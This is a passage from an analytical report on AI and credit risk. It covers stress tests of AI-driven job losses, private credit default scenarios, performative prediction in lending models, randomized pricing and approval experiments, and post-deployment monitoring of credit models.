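The stress test's result also depends on AI exposure harming workers, which is much less certain. The Brookings Institution measures exposure as the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could help someone finish in half the time or less. Anderson and Kogler report that computer and mathematical work scores 75% on this measure and construction scores 5.6%. A programmer who works twice as fast might lose her job or get a raise. If raises were more common, the same correlation between exposure and income would make the safest borrowers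 even safer. The stress test assumes the harmful outcome, as a stress test should, so its result cannot be evidence that exposure is harmful.

### What "sixfold" could mean

The sixfold difference could be between percentage increases in capital or between increases in euros. Hurlin and Pérignon's summary of the result is consistent with both interpretations, which imply very different things about who defaults.

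The Basel formula for mortgages shows why. It uses Vasicek's formula, described earlier, with a correlation of 0.15 and an economy so bad that only one year in 1,000 is worse:

capital = loan × share lost after default × (default rate in that economy − PD)

The table applies it to two invented borrowers, each with a €200,000 loan of which the bank would lose 20% after a default.

| | Safe borrower | Risky borrower |
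|---|---|---|
| PD now | 0.2% | 4% |
| Capital now | €1,280 | €9,360 |
| Capital if PD doubles | €2,130 (+66%) | €13,230 (+41%) |
| Capital if PD rises by half a percentage point | €3,150 (+145%) | €9,970 (+7%) |

Required capital rises fastest with PD when PD is low. If AI added half a percentage point to both borrowers' PDs, the safe borrower's required capital would rise about three times as much as the other's in euros and 22 times as much in percentage terms. Part of any large gap between the classes therefore comes from the capital formula, regardless of how AI affects people's incomes.

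On the percentage reading, sixfold is a fairly weak claim. It would hold for these two borrowers if AI doubled the safe one's PD and raised the risky one's by about a fifth. But the safe borrower's PD would then rise by only 0.2 points from 0.2%, and the risky one's by about 0.8 points from 4%, so AI would cause four times as many extra defaults among risky borrowers as among safe ones. On the euro reading, the claim is much stronger, because AI would have to add about twice as many points to the safe borrower's PD as to the risky one's.

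Neither reading requires the safest borrowers to become the riskiest, as they did in the invented example at the start. A bank could rank its borrowers correctly and still hold far too little capital against the safest ones.

### The Federal Reserve's 2026 recession

The Federal Reserve's annual stress test assumes a much larger shock that spreads through the economy differently. In the 2026 scenario, investors suddenly become much less willing to take risks, and share prices fall by about 58% in three quarters. Households then spend less, firms cut jobs, and unemployment climbs from 4.5% at the end of 2025 to 10% in the third quarter of 2027. House prices fall by 30% and commercial property prices by 39%.

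The Federal Reserve (2026) projected that the 32 banks tested would lose more than $708 billion and that their main capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%, the smallest decline since 2020 according to The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test*. Projected loan losses were higher than the year before, but higher interest income more than offset the increase. The results will not change banks' capital requirements, because the Fed is keeping the current ones until 2027, when it plans to use revised loss models.

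The Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* put losses on first mortgages at $23 billion, or 3% of the total, compared with $203 billion on credit cards. If AI tripled the mortgage losses and changed nothing else, the total would rise by about 6%. The largest banks could probably absorb that, but a lender that makes only mortgages to professionals would find a tripling much harder to survive.

An AI shock might also combine economic conditions that this scenario keeps apart. The Fed uses a model of the economy to find the output, incomes and inflation that fit the assumed rise in unemployment, so output falls as people lose work. If employers replaced staff with software, output and share prices could rise along with unemployment. Interest rates might then stay high instead of falling as they do in the Fed's scenario.

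### One unemployment rate for everybody

The Fed's scenario has 28 variables but only one unemployment rate, which covers everyone aged 16 and over. The Fed's loss models combine the scenario with each bank's data on its loans and their risks (Federal Reserve, 2026). But two shocks with the same national unemployment rate can cause very different losses.

Suppose high earners are a fifth of workers but owe half of all mortgage debt. The figures below are invented.

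| | Rise in unemployment, ordinary recession | Rise in unemployment, AI shock |
|---|---|---|
| High earners | 0.8 points | 6 points |
| Everyone else | 2.3 points | 1 point |
| National rate | 2 points | 2 points |
| Share of mortgage debt owed by the newly unemployed | 1.55% | 3.5% |

A model fitted to ordinary recessions would predict the same losses in both cases because the national rate rises by 2 points in each, but more than twice as much mortgage debt is at risk in the AI shock.

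Savings could offset the difference. With these numbers, the two shocks would cause equal defaults if high earners who lost their jobs were a quarter as likely to default as others who did. If they were half as likely, the AI shock would cause about 50% more defaults than the recession.

Letting the effect of unemployment vary with income would not necessarily help. If few high earners lost their jobs in past recessions, a model fitted to that data would estimate that national unemployment hardly affects them. It would then predict the smallest losses in the group where an AI shock would cause the largest. More recent data are also a problem because the estimated effect of unemployment on car-loan defaults almost vanished after 2020. According to HEC Paris' *How AI creates blind spots in stress tests*, Hurlin and Pérignon argued in The Banker that banks' traditional stress tests underestimate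 AI risk among high earners. The arithmetic supports their argument if AI does concentrate job losses in this group.

Anderson and Kogler took the national rise in unemployment and fall in house prices from the 2008 crisis and concentrated both in the metropolitan areas most exposed to AI. They applied this scenario to about 500,000 US mortgages that fall outside "qualified mortgage" standards, often because borrowers prove their income with bank statements. In the scenario, lifetime defaults rose from 3.6% to 7.4%, and losses rose from 0.5% to 2.2% of the amount lent.

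Defaults rose most in places such as Washington and San Francisco. Anderson and Kogler acknowledge that this pattern is "by construction", because they applied the shock there.

The scenario does not reproduce the safe-tail paradox. Defaults roughly doubled at every loan-to-value ratio, so the riskiest loans had the largest increase in percentage points. The default rate rose by 6.7 points for borrowers who owed more than 80% of their home's value, and by 1.3 points for those who owed 40% or less. One reason may be that the shock depended on where borrowers lived, not on their occupation, so an accountant and a plumber in Boston received the same shock. A scenario would have to distinguish between occupations to put the extra risk on the safest borrowers.

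### Worst cases for company loans

Private credit is lending to companies by investment funds rather than banks. Many of the borrowers are software firms, whose products AI might replace. Bloomberg Law's *Private Credit Defaults Would Hit 13% in UBS Worst Case for AI* (2026) reported on 2 February that the bank UBS projected defaults of 13% if AI disruption was "aggressive". UBS projected 8% for leveraged loans, which banks arrange for heavily indebted companies and sell to investors, and 4% for high-yield bonds, which companies with weak credit ratings issue.

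UBS raised all three worst cases before the end of the month, to 15%, 10% and 6%, according to Financial Planning's *Private credit fears deepen with UBS warning of 15% defaults*. The UBS strategists put actual private credit defaults at between 3% and 5%, and attributed the change to "a clearer catalyst", meaning rapid and severe disruption from AI. A scenario that changes by two percentage points in a few weeks rests largely on judgement. Thairath reported that UBS also had a milder baseline, in which private credit defaults rose to at most 4% by the end of 2026.

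Investors' losses depend on both the default rate and the share of each defaulted loan that lenders lose. *Stress in global private credit markets*, a European Central Bank study by Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues (2026), assumes that 30% of software loans default and lenders lose 80% of each, while 10% of other private credit defaults and lenders lose 50%. If a quarter of all loans went to software firms, these assumptions would produce UBS's 15% default rate and a loss of nearly 10% of the money lent. If lenders instead lost 50% on every default, the same default rate would produce a loss of only 7.5%.

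Cera and colleagues found that euro-area banks would lose at most 1.3% of their equity, because they have lent little to private credit funds and are usually first in line for repayment. Insurers and pension funds fared worse, mainly because the scenario also assumed a 30% fall in share prices and a 25% fall in the value of high-yield bonds. Most of the damage therefore came from the assumed panic among investors rather than from the defaults.

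Private credit has since deteriorated, though AI does not seem to be the main reason. The Chinese-language commentary *美国私人信贷违约创纪录意味着什么* (周, 2026) cites figures from the rating agency Fitch showing that a record 6.3% of US private credit borrowers defaulted in the 12 months to August 2026. The rate was 9.9% in both healthcare services and industrial manufacturing, but only 0.6% in software, down from 1.2% a month earlier. 周 blames interest rates that stayed high for longer than lenders had planned. Fitch counts some extensions of a loan's repayment date as defaults, so its rate is not strictly comparable with UBS's.

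*Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* (Noto, 2026) reports that defaults nearly doubled in the third quarter of 2026 and that healthcare was again hit hardest. The increase came from broken covenants (conditions in the loan contract, such as a limit on debt), not missed payments.

Software firms could still run into trouble when they need new loans. In March 2026 Morgan Stanley predicted that defaults in direct lending, the main kind of private credit, would reach 8%, although its analysts said AI had yet to affect the market in a "material way". They pointed out that software borrowers had more debt, and less income to cover their interest, than those in any other major sector, according to Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley Sees Private Credit Default Rates Reaching 8%* (2026). JPMorgan expects a default rate of 4.5% for leveraged loans in 2027, up from 1.96% in October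 2026, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Projects U.S. Leveraged-Loan Default Rate at 4.5% in 2027* (2026). That forecast is less than half of UBS's worst case.

### When AI spending falls

UBS's worst case assumes that AI works very well very soon, but lenders could also lose money if AI disappoints the people paying for it. The Chicago Fed's *Tail Risk for Banks Posed by Investments in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (February 2026) examines this danger. If investors stop funding software companies, those companies spend less on computing. Chip makers, power companies and data centres then lose customers and may be unable to repay their loans.

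A bank that lends to all of these industries may think it has spread its risk, even though much of that risk depends on the same spending. In Vasicek's terms, the correlation between the loans is higher than it looks. The Chicago Fed article describes these links between industries but does not estimate their strength, so it is closer to an outline of a stress test than a finished one.

It does measure large banks' exposure. Their outstanding business loans to the software, chip and energy industries average 9% of tier 1 capital, the core money that absorbs a bank's losses. The figure is about 25% if it includes credit the banks have promised but not yet paid out. The larger figure matters because companies in trouble tend to draw on their credit lines before they default.

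Software companies are the weakest borrowers. About 26% of the banks' commitments to them are rated B or lower, which means a real risk of default, compared with 13% across all business lending. Arrears were still low in late 2025.

As a rough estimate, the average large bank would lose about 6% of its tier 1 capital if companies drew all the credit promised to them, 30% of them defaulted, and banks lost 80% of each defaulted loan, as in Cera and colleagues' software shock. That would hurt the bank but would not by itself make it fail. The estimate is too high in that many companies in these industries have little to do with AI, but it also leaves out bank loans to private credit funds that invest in AI. The Chicago Fed says this lending is hard to measure with regulatory data.

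AI success can cause some of the same losses as AI disappointment. The Chicago Fed notes that a large gain in the efficiency of AI models could reduce demand for chips and power. Such a breakthrough could hurt the companies that build data centres while helping employers to replace office staff.

### Why defaults might stay low

All of these scenarios assume that an AI shock does serious damage, but there is a reasonable case that it would not. Companies that use AI well should earn more and find their debts easier to repay. Euro-area banks apparently expect this, since they have lowered their estimates of default risk for firms in exposed industries. But higher profits do not help employees whose jobs have been cut, so they reassure business lenders more than mortgage lenders.

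People who lose their jobs may also find new ones. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulated a labour market in which AI systems compete with people for jobs. When AI cost 70% of a human wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points, but most dismissed workers found work again. Cheaper AI displaced fewer people because it led firms to expand. When AI cost as much as a human, firms dismissed no one, but unemployment rose by 9.2 points because they hired fewer people.

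The second case is less alarming for a lender than its unemployment figure suggests, because borrowers who already have jobs keep them and most of the harm falls on people too young to have a mortgage. US payroll data show a similar pattern so far. However, the simulated result depends heavily on how much more customers buy when prices fall. In practice, workers in exposed US occupations have been taking longer to find new jobs, which is evidence against an easy recovery.

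Home equity gives mortgage lenders more solid protection. About half of the debt that Anderson and Kogler studied was on homes where the borrower owed less than 60% of the value. If house prices fell by 30%, those borrowers would still owe less than 86% of what their homes were worth, so most could sell and repay in full. Borrowers had much less equity in the mid-2000s. Equity would protect lenders least where AI layoffs were most concentrated, because many people in the same city would be trying to sell at once.

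The best evidence that a severe shock need not cause a wave of defaults comes from 2020, when unemployment soared but government payments kept households solvent. Governments acted quickly because millions of people lost their jobs within weeks. Automation that raised unemployment by half a point a year might never look like an emergency, even if as many people eventually lost their jobs.

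## Measuring how a model's use changes outcomes

Stress tests assume the size of an outside shift, and simulations of performative prediction assume the strength of deployment feedback. A lender can measure that feedback, at least over short periods, but not by studying old loan files. *Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) proves why such files are not enough and works out what data would be. The paper is mainly about financial markets, where traders acting on a forecast move the price it was meant to predict, but the argument also applies to credit.

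### The feedback gap

As before, historical risk is a model's average error when nobody acts on its predictions, and deployment risk is its average error once people do. Schmitt makes deployment risk depend on adoption, the share of the market's money or customers that the predictions affect. The same model can therefore have a low deployment risk when one small fund uses it and a high one when half the market does. The feedback gap is the difference:

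feedback gap = deployment risk − historical risk

The gap measures prediction error, not harm. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of US school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then help them. If the help works, many of those pupils graduate and the model looks wrong, so the large gap reflects a benefit. In contrast, the lender whose interest rates doubled its default rate has a negative gap even though it harmed its borrowers, because its prediction of 4% is wrong on the old data but right after deployment.

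### Old data fit every strength of feedback

Schmitt's simplest model is linear:

outcome = μ + β × action + noise

Here μ is the part of the outcome that past information predicts, and β is the strength of feedback. If nobody acted on predictions in the past, the action is zero in every record, so every value of β fits the old data equally well. Collecting more of the same data would not help estimate β.

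Deployment risk still depends on β. Suppose a model predicts μ perfectly, the action equals the prediction, the average squared prediction is 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25. After deployment, the model's average squared error is β² + 0.25, which is 0.25 without feedback, 0.5 if β is 0.5, and 1.25 if β is 1. In the lending example, 2% of borrowers default before the lender acts on any prediction. The default rate in the old records is 2% whether the multiplier is 0, 0.5 or 0.9, but retraining leads to a default rate of 2%, 4% or 20%, respectively.

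Real loan files record lenders' actions, such as the interest rate on each loan, but they are of limited help in measuring the effects of those actions. If a lender has always charged riskier applicants more, its files show high rates and high defaults together, and they can't be used to separate the effect of the rate from the risk that led to it. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) makes this point about human experts as well as models. An expert's predictions depend on people's traits, so people who received different predictions would have had different outcomes even without the predictions.

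### When the better model becomes the worse one

Feedback can also reverse the ranking of two models. In Schmitt's example, the outcome is a signal H plus noise. H averages zero with a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. A full predictor forecasts H, and a cautious one forecasts a quarter of H. Acting on a forecast works against it, as when funds buy a share that they expect to rise and so use up the gain:

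outcome = H − 1.35 × adoption × forecast + noise

For a predictor that forecasts c × H, the average squared error is

(c × (1 + 1.35 × adoption) − 1)² + 0.25

| Adoption | Full predictor's error | Cautious predictor's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.444 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 1.42 | 0.48 |

The full predictor gets worse with adoption because its users' trades shrink the movement it forecast, while the cautious predictor gets better because the movement shrinks towards its forecast. The cautious predictor becomes the more accurate one at an adoption of about 0.44. At 0.8, the full predictor has almost three times the error of the cautious one, despite having done better on historical data. Each row compares the predictors on different outcomes, since each one's users have changed the outcomes it forecast. Schmitt cites the quantitative funds' losses of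 August 2007 as a real case of similar strategies failing together.

Knowing how strong the feedback is would help more than choosing between these two. At an adoption of 0.8, a model that forecast 0.48 × H would bring the error back down to 0.25.

For lenders, how easily these two predictors change places depends on the direction of feedback. They do so easily when a lender's actions work against its forecast, as when a bank helps customers it expects to default. When a prediction helps to bring itself about, as when the bank charges those customers higher interest, the predictors would change places only if feedback strength times adoption exceeded 1.

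### What random variation adds

If a lender varies its actions at random, the actions no longer depend on borrowers' traits, and an ordinary regression can estimate β. Schmitt proves that the error in the estimated deployment risk shrinks as the data grow, roughly halving each time the sample quadruples. The guarantee weakens if the actions hardly vary. It covers only the short run and assumes that the response is linear. If the true response is curved, as the effect of large trades on prices is, some error remains however large the sample.

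Suppose a lender takes 20,000 similar borrowers and randomly charges half of them the interest rate it would set for a predicted default rate of 2%, and the other half the interest rate it would set for 4%. In the lending example, 3% of the first group and 4% of the second would default, so the estimated multiplier is 0.5. But with 10,000 borrowers in each group, the 95% range for the multiplier runs from about 0.25 to 0.75. Even if the average default rate of 3.5% across both groups is right, retraining could settle at a default rate between 3.7% and 5%.

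Gower-Winter and Krempl propose a test that a lender could run before it has a model at all. It assigns predictions at random, acts on them, and checks whether outcomes differ between the groups. They estimate the number of people needed in each group as

n = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

where s is the sum of the two groups' default rates and d is the difference between them. For rates of 3% and 4%, n is about 2,600. In practice a lender should plan for more, because at that size the test would detect a real effect only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection takes about twice as many people. The formula also assumes that a prediction affects everyone in the same way. If a high price drove some borrowers into default and led others to repay sooner, the two effects could cancel and the test would find nothing.

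### Random interest rates on a Mexican credit card

Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2025) report an experiment of this type in *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards*. From March 2007 to May 2009, a large Mexican bank randomly assigned terms to 144,000 existing holders of a card aimed at people with little or no credit history. They paid 15%, 25%, 35% or 45% annual interest and each month had to repay at least 5% or 10% of what they owed.

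Cutting the interest rate from 45% to 15% lowered default over the 26 months by 2.5 percentage points, compared with a base rate of 19%. The cut had no effect on default among the newest customers. Mexican central bank regulators knew the market well but greatly overestimated the effect of interest rates on default, predicting an average fall of 8.6 points.

These figures give a rough estimate of the multiplier, which had to be assumed in the simulated credit markets. Each additional percentage point of interest raised the default rate by about 0.08 percentage points. If the bank had raised its annual rate by a full percentage point for every extra percentage point of predicted default, the multiplier would have been about 0.08 rather than 0.5. Feedback would then raise the default rate by less than a tenth, and retraining would converge almost immediately.

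Castellanos and colleagues also matched the cardholders to their employment records and looked at people who lost jobs when their employers downsized. Job loss raised the chance of default by 7.6 percentage points over 18 months, seven times the effect of the 30-point difference in interest rates over the same period. Job losses in the wider economy would have been a much bigger threat to this bank than its own pricing.

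The result may not carry over to mortgages. Job loss and higher card payments had similar effects on default per peso lost. A household's loss of 1,000 pesos over 18 months raised default by 0.36 to 0.51 points. A rise in mortgage rates usually takes much more of a household's income than a rise in card rates, so feedback could be stronger in mortgages.

The bank also tested people who already had the card, so the experiment cannot show how a price changes who applies. In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2009) separated this effect from the effect of price on repayment. They sent 58,000 offers to former clients of a South African lender, each with a random interest rate, and revealed the contract rate, also random, only after the client accepted. They measured the effect of price on repayment by comparing clients who accepted the same offered rate but received different contract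 rates. To see whom each price attracts, they compared clients who had accepted different offered rates but received the same contract rate.

Random pricing costs the lender interest on the customers it undercharges, and makes some customers pay more than others by chance. A lender can reduce the second problem by randomising only discounts from its usual price, but the effects of small discounts are hard to detect. By Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula, detecting the effect of a five-point change in the Mexican card's rate would take nearly 70,000 customers in each group, compared with about 1,800 for the 30-point change.

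Performative effects can be much larger where people can change their behaviour without effort or expense. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, gave more than 80 volunteers a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and collected about 57,000 queries. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%. The researchers needed no help from Google, but an outside researcher would need a bank's agreement to vary its prices.

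### When historical testing is good enough

Schmitt also gives a condition under which a lender can rely on historical tests. For decisions one step ahead:

size of feedback gap ≤ L × average of (κ × size of action)

L is the most the loss can change when the outcome changes by one unit, and κ is the most that a unit of action can shift the outcomes of people with a given history. A simple model that controls a lot of money can have a much larger gap than a complicated model that affects few customers.

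The Mexican results can illustrate the bound. With squared error on each loan, L is at most 1. If a new model changed everyone's interest rate by five points, and each point shifted default by 0.08 points, the gap would be at most about 0.004. At a default rate of 19%, predicting 19% for everyone gives an average squared error of about 0.154, so feedback would change the measured error by less than 3%. A historical test would be adequate for that pricing decision but not for deciding whom to refuse, because a refusal is a much larger action than a five-point rate change and the experiment did not measure its effect.

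### Applicants the lender turned down

A lender sees repayment only from the applicants it approves, so its data can be misleading even without feedback. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with an extreme case. Nine tenths of applicants have one trait, a tenth have another, and everyone would repay. The lender starts with a model that slightly favours the smaller group and approves only its members. They all repay, so retraining makes the model favour them as strongly as its settings allow. If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, the same retraining would lead to a model that approves all applicants.

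A lender can estimate how many rejected applicants would have repaid by approving some applicants at random. Monedo, an online lender, did this for 1,967 small loans in Spain, and *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used the results to check the usual ways of testing a credit model. Of the loans approved in the normal way, 39% went bad, meaning the borrower missed payments for at least three consecutive months, compared with 66% of those approved at random. Monedo normally approved 20–40% of applicants, so these figures imply that about 16–27% of the people it rejected would have repaid.

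Testing only on normally approved loans made the model look too good. Its ranking score on the random sample was about 0.80 (guessing would score 0.5), and estimates based on approved loans were typically off by 0.12. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced this error to about 0.01 by including rejected applicants in the test. They simulated each rejected applicant's outcome many times, based on the applicant's estimated risk, and averaged the results. Training on guessed outcomes helped less, and the best method raised the ranking score only from 0.80 to 0.82.

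Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method for lenders that don't approve any applicants at random. The lender assumes a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, then retrains the model against roughly the worst case within those ranges. This keeps the model within a known distance of the stable model, but that distance grows with the number of rejections and the width of the ranges. A lender that knows nothing about the people it rejects has to use a range of 0 to 100%.

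Random approval is expensive. Monedo's random loans included about 530 more bad ones than the same number of normal approvals would have. Random approval is also ethically awkward, since the lender knowingly lends to people who will probably fail to repay and may end up with worse credit records. A lender can limit the damage by making the loans small or by randomising only among applicants just below its cut-off, but the second approach gives it no information about those further below it.

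Random approvals show how applicants repay when they get the loan, but not how the loan affects them. A loan may keep a struggling firm in business or add a debt it cannot repay. To measure that effect, the lender would also have to follow a similar group of refused applicants, perhaps through their payments on other debts.

### Holdout groups and staggered release

An organisation can keep a random part of the population outside the model's influence instead of varying individual decisions. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for medical risk scores. Doctors treat patients in the holdout group without seeing the score, so it doesn't affect those patients' outcomes, and the hospital can safely fit the next version of the model to them. A larger group gives a better model but leaves more patients without a score. With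 a well-chosen group size, the total harm from missing scores and model error grows more slowly than the population, so a population eight times as large has about half the harm per person.

A bank that uses probabilities of default (PDs) to decide which customers to help could treat a few randomly chosen customers as it did before. Comparing them with the rest would show how many defaults the help prevents. But some of those customers would default when help could have prevented it, and this harm is greatest when the help works best. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) discusses the same dilemma in medicine. It warns that holding patients out without consent may damage trust, while relying on volunteers may produce a biased group and therefore worse risk scores for everyone.

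In a staggered release, every branch eventually gets the model, but in random order. Branches still waiting for it serve as a comparison. This design measures the effect of the whole release, including changes in how staff work, and is easier to defend than a permanent holdout. Its main drawback is delay. The comparison also ends once every branch has the model, which may be before most loans have had time to default. The design needs many branches because, with only a few, one local factory closure could distort the result.

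How staff respond to a model can complicate either design. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses data from an earlier experiment with judges to simulate how their response can depend on who receives the model's advice, how often the model recommends action and how accurate it is. A loan officer who sees scores for half of her applicants may start to judge the other half differently too.

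Technology companies often use a safer test called shadow evaluation. They run a new model on live cases and record its output, but act only on the old model's. Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues recommend it in *From More to Better* (2026) for comparing the quality, safety and computing cost of AI models. It would show a lender how well the new model performs on today's applicants, which might reveal a shift with outside causes. It cannot show how using the new model would change outcomes, because nobody acts on its predictions.

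### Cut-offs that already exist

Some lenders can learn about feedback without an experiment by using score cut-offs, as Khoei did to compare software with human underwriters. If a bank approves everyone who scores at least 650, it can compare how applicants just above and just below that score later manage their other debts. The difference shows how the loan affected applicants near the cut-off.

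The method costs little and raises few ethical problems, since the bank would have made the same decisions anyway. It fails if applicants learn where the cut-off is and push their scores just above it. Mahrous and Di Pietro also point out that moving a cut-off affects only the applicants whose decision flips, so a bank with a cut-off of 650 learns little about someone with a score of 500.

*Performative Power* (2022) shows that observational evidence can still reveal substantial influence. In a search advertising study it draws on, showing an ad in the first position instead of the second produced 0.0048 more clicks per display, about 21% of the second position's click rate.

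### Simulated trials

A simulator lets a researcher try policies that would be too dangerous or slow to test on people. Fofanah's simulated labour market, for example, has versions with different AI costs, costs of firing workers and customer responses to lower prices. Each version runs 30 times with AI and 30 times without. Paired runs use the same random draws, so the difference between them is the effect of AI in that simulated economy.

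Those runs show what follows from the simulator's rules, not how real employers behave. Repeating them narrows the margin of error but cannot show that the rules are right. The easiest useful check is whether a simulator reproduces an experiment that its builders did not use. A simulator of card borrowers that predicted the regulators' 8.6-point fall in default would fail that check against the Mexican results.

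Chou and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether simulated evidence can replace live experiments. They note that simulation is most attractive where real trials are scarce or risky, but errors may also do the most harm there. Running a simulation doesn't directly harm borrowers, so the ethical risk comes from acting on a wrong result.

### One labour market for everyone

All these comparisons have trouble measuring economy-wide change. In a lender's pricing trial, both groups live in the same economy, so if employers automate office work during the trial, defaults rise in both groups and the rise cancels out of the comparison. This helps the lender isolate the effect of its own pricing, but the trial cannot measure the effect of the automation.

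The treatment and control groups in a trial can also affect each other. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs, and an AI tool doubles a user's chance of being hired relative to a non-user. If a trial gives the tool to 100 people, about 18% of them find work, compared with 9% of the others. If everyone gets the tool, 10% find work, the same share as without it. The trial correctly measures the advantage of having the tool when others do not, but that advantage disappears when everyone has it.

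*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studies an AI tool for writing cover letters by comparing workers with and without access to it. This comparison measures the benefit of access plus any difference in how the changed market affects the two groups, so it misses any market change that hurts or helps both groups equally. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) makes a related criticism of controlled experiments on AI and productivity. Because these experiments do not show how firms will respond, they cannot be used to determine whether employment and wages will rise or fall.

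Comparisons between occupations have a similar weakness. Some of the young people missing from exposed occupations in the payroll data may have taken jobs in less exposed ones. Each such move lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other, so the 19% gap between the groups may overstate how many young people AI has kept out of work.

A lender's small trial can also miss crowding. At 5% adoption, the full predictor in Schmitt's example has an error of 0.25 and the cautious one 0.79, so a trial at that scale would favour the full predictor, even though it does worse than the cautious one at 80%. Researchers could foresee this from the trial only by estimating the strength of feedback and extrapolating, which requires the response to stay linear. That is doubtful in credit, because rejected applicants can go elsewhere during a trial but not once every bank has adopted the same model.

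### Randomising whole markets

Researchers can measure some of these effects by randomising in two stages. They first choose at random what share of people in each local market will receive a treatment, then choose at random who receives it. Comparing treated and untreated people in the same market gives the advantage of being treated. Comparing those untreated people with people in a market where nobody is treated shows how the treatment affects people who don't receive it.

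In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested job-placement help for young, educated job seekers in 235 French labour markets. The share of job seekers offered help varied between markets, from 0% to 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. After eight months, those offered help were more likely to have a stable job. But in the 2012 working paper, they report that the gains soon faded and seem to have come partly at the expense of job seekers who were not offered help, especially where jobs were scarce. An ordinary trial could easily have missed that the programme had very little net benefit.

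A Danish experiment found a similar effect with online job recommendations. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) reports that treated people's earnings and working hours rose by 8.5–9.5% in regions where fewer than half of job seekers received the advice. A summary by Altmann, Glenny and Mahlstedt, *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, reports that treated people did no better than the control group where more than three quarters received it. People who follow the same recommendations compete for the same vacancies.

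Lenders could use the same design to study crowding by varying, from city to city, the share of applicants whom a shared model assesses. This would be hard to organise because competing banks would have to cooperate, probably under a regulator. A study of 235 cities would also have only 235 independent markets, however many borrowers lived in them. Ethical concerns would be wider than in an ordinary trial, because residents who never took part could find it harder to borrow.

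Randomising AI adoption by city would only partly measure its effect on jobs. Nobody can realistically assign adoption at random to all the employers in a city. Even if someone could, the effects would spread to untreated cities, since a firm that automates may take customers from firms elsewhere, and remote workers compete across the whole country. Interest rates and share prices would also change in those cities because they respond to the national economy. Randomising cities can measure how people in one place compete for jobs or loans, but not how AI affects the whole economy, because there is no second national economy without AI for comparison.

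## Oversight and evaluation after release

Experiments can measure only part of a model's effect, so a lender also has to watch what happens once the model is in use. Lenders have more practice at this than most users of AI because they have monitored credit models for decades. They also eventually learn which borrowers defaulted.

### What a lender can see, and when

Drift monitoring means comparing a model's current inputs, predictions and results with those from the period it was fitted to. Lenders usually start with applicants' traits, which they know at once. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The lender sorts applicants into groups, often by score, and adds up over the groups:

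PSI = sum of (current share − old share) × ln(current share / old share)

The index is zero if the shares have not changed. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.25 signals a large change.

The index can miss errors in a model, as the invented lender from the first section shows. When AI tripled job losses among salaried borrowers, their probability of default (PD) was badly wrong, but a PSI based on the lender's two groups of borrowers would have been zero. The same PSI would have been 0.42 when the share of manual workers rose from half to 80%, although the PDs were still correct.

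Only repayment data can reveal the second problem, and they arrive late. An office worker who loses her job in January might live on savings until June, miss her first payment in July, and be in default, under the Basel definition, in October. Her lender could see in August that a payment was 30 days late, but many borrowers catch up after that point, so early arrears are a noisier signal.

### Adjusting models by hand and replacing them

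In 2020, large US banks had just adopted an accounting rule called current expected credit losses (CECL), which requires a bank to set aside an allowance for all the losses it expects over a loan's life as soon as it makes the loan. The allowance therefore depends on a forecast of the economy as well as a model of borrowers. Canals-Cerda reports that professional forecasters' average prediction of US unemployment a year ahead had never missed by more than about 4 percentage points before the pandemic, but missed by 9 in 2020. Allowances at banks using the new rule peaked in the second quarter of 2020, while loan write-offs fell to record lows.

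Banks responded by changing their models' output by hand, which they call applying an overlay. Canals-Cerda read the annual reports of ten large banks and transcripts of their calls with investors, and found that the banks tended to be cautious. They often did not count the full benefit of government support in case it had only delayed losses. Internationally, some banks left pandemic data out of their models, while others included it and corrected the results by hand.

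An overlay is the only quick way to use information that is not yet in the loan data, such as an employer's announcement that it will automate its accounts department. But it is hard to test because it rests on judgement about a situation with few precedents. Canals-Cerda regards heavy use of overlays as a sign of weakness in the underlying models. An overlay can also cause deployment feedback. If a bank quadruples accountants' PDs after an alarming news story, it may charge them more or refuse to refinance them, and some may default as a result. If other banks respond to the story in the same way, crowding makes this worse.

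Before choosing a remedy, a bank needs to know whether its economic forecast or its model of borrowers was wrong. It can rerun the model with the unemployment and house prices that actually followed, as Fritsch and Prescott did for car loans. If the error remains, the link between the economy and default has probably changed. Canals-Cerda, following Hendry and a co-author, distinguishes a one-off extreme event from a lasting change in economic relationships. A temporary overlay suits a one-off event, but a lasting change calls for re-estimating the model on new data. Job automation would probably be a lasting change, but a lasting change can look like a one-off event in the first year.

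Canals-Cerda found that re-estimation improved forecasts significantly once the data included some experience of the new conditions. He recommends simple models to make re-estimation quicker. The bank uses basic machine learning to sort its loans into groups with similar risk and fits a standard statistical model to each group. In a test on more than 20 years of US car loans, this method did not reduce forecasting performance, and a bank can run several such models side by side. Forecasts for some groups may also go wrong before others, which would give the bank an early warning. For detecting AI's effects, the most useful groups would probably be occupations, if the bank records them reliably.

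Simple models are faster to build and approve, but they don't shorten the wait for data on defaults. Suppose a bank needs 12 months to collect defaults and another 12 to build, check and approve a complicated model. A simple model that takes one month to build and approve would cut the total from 24 months to 13.

### What the rules require

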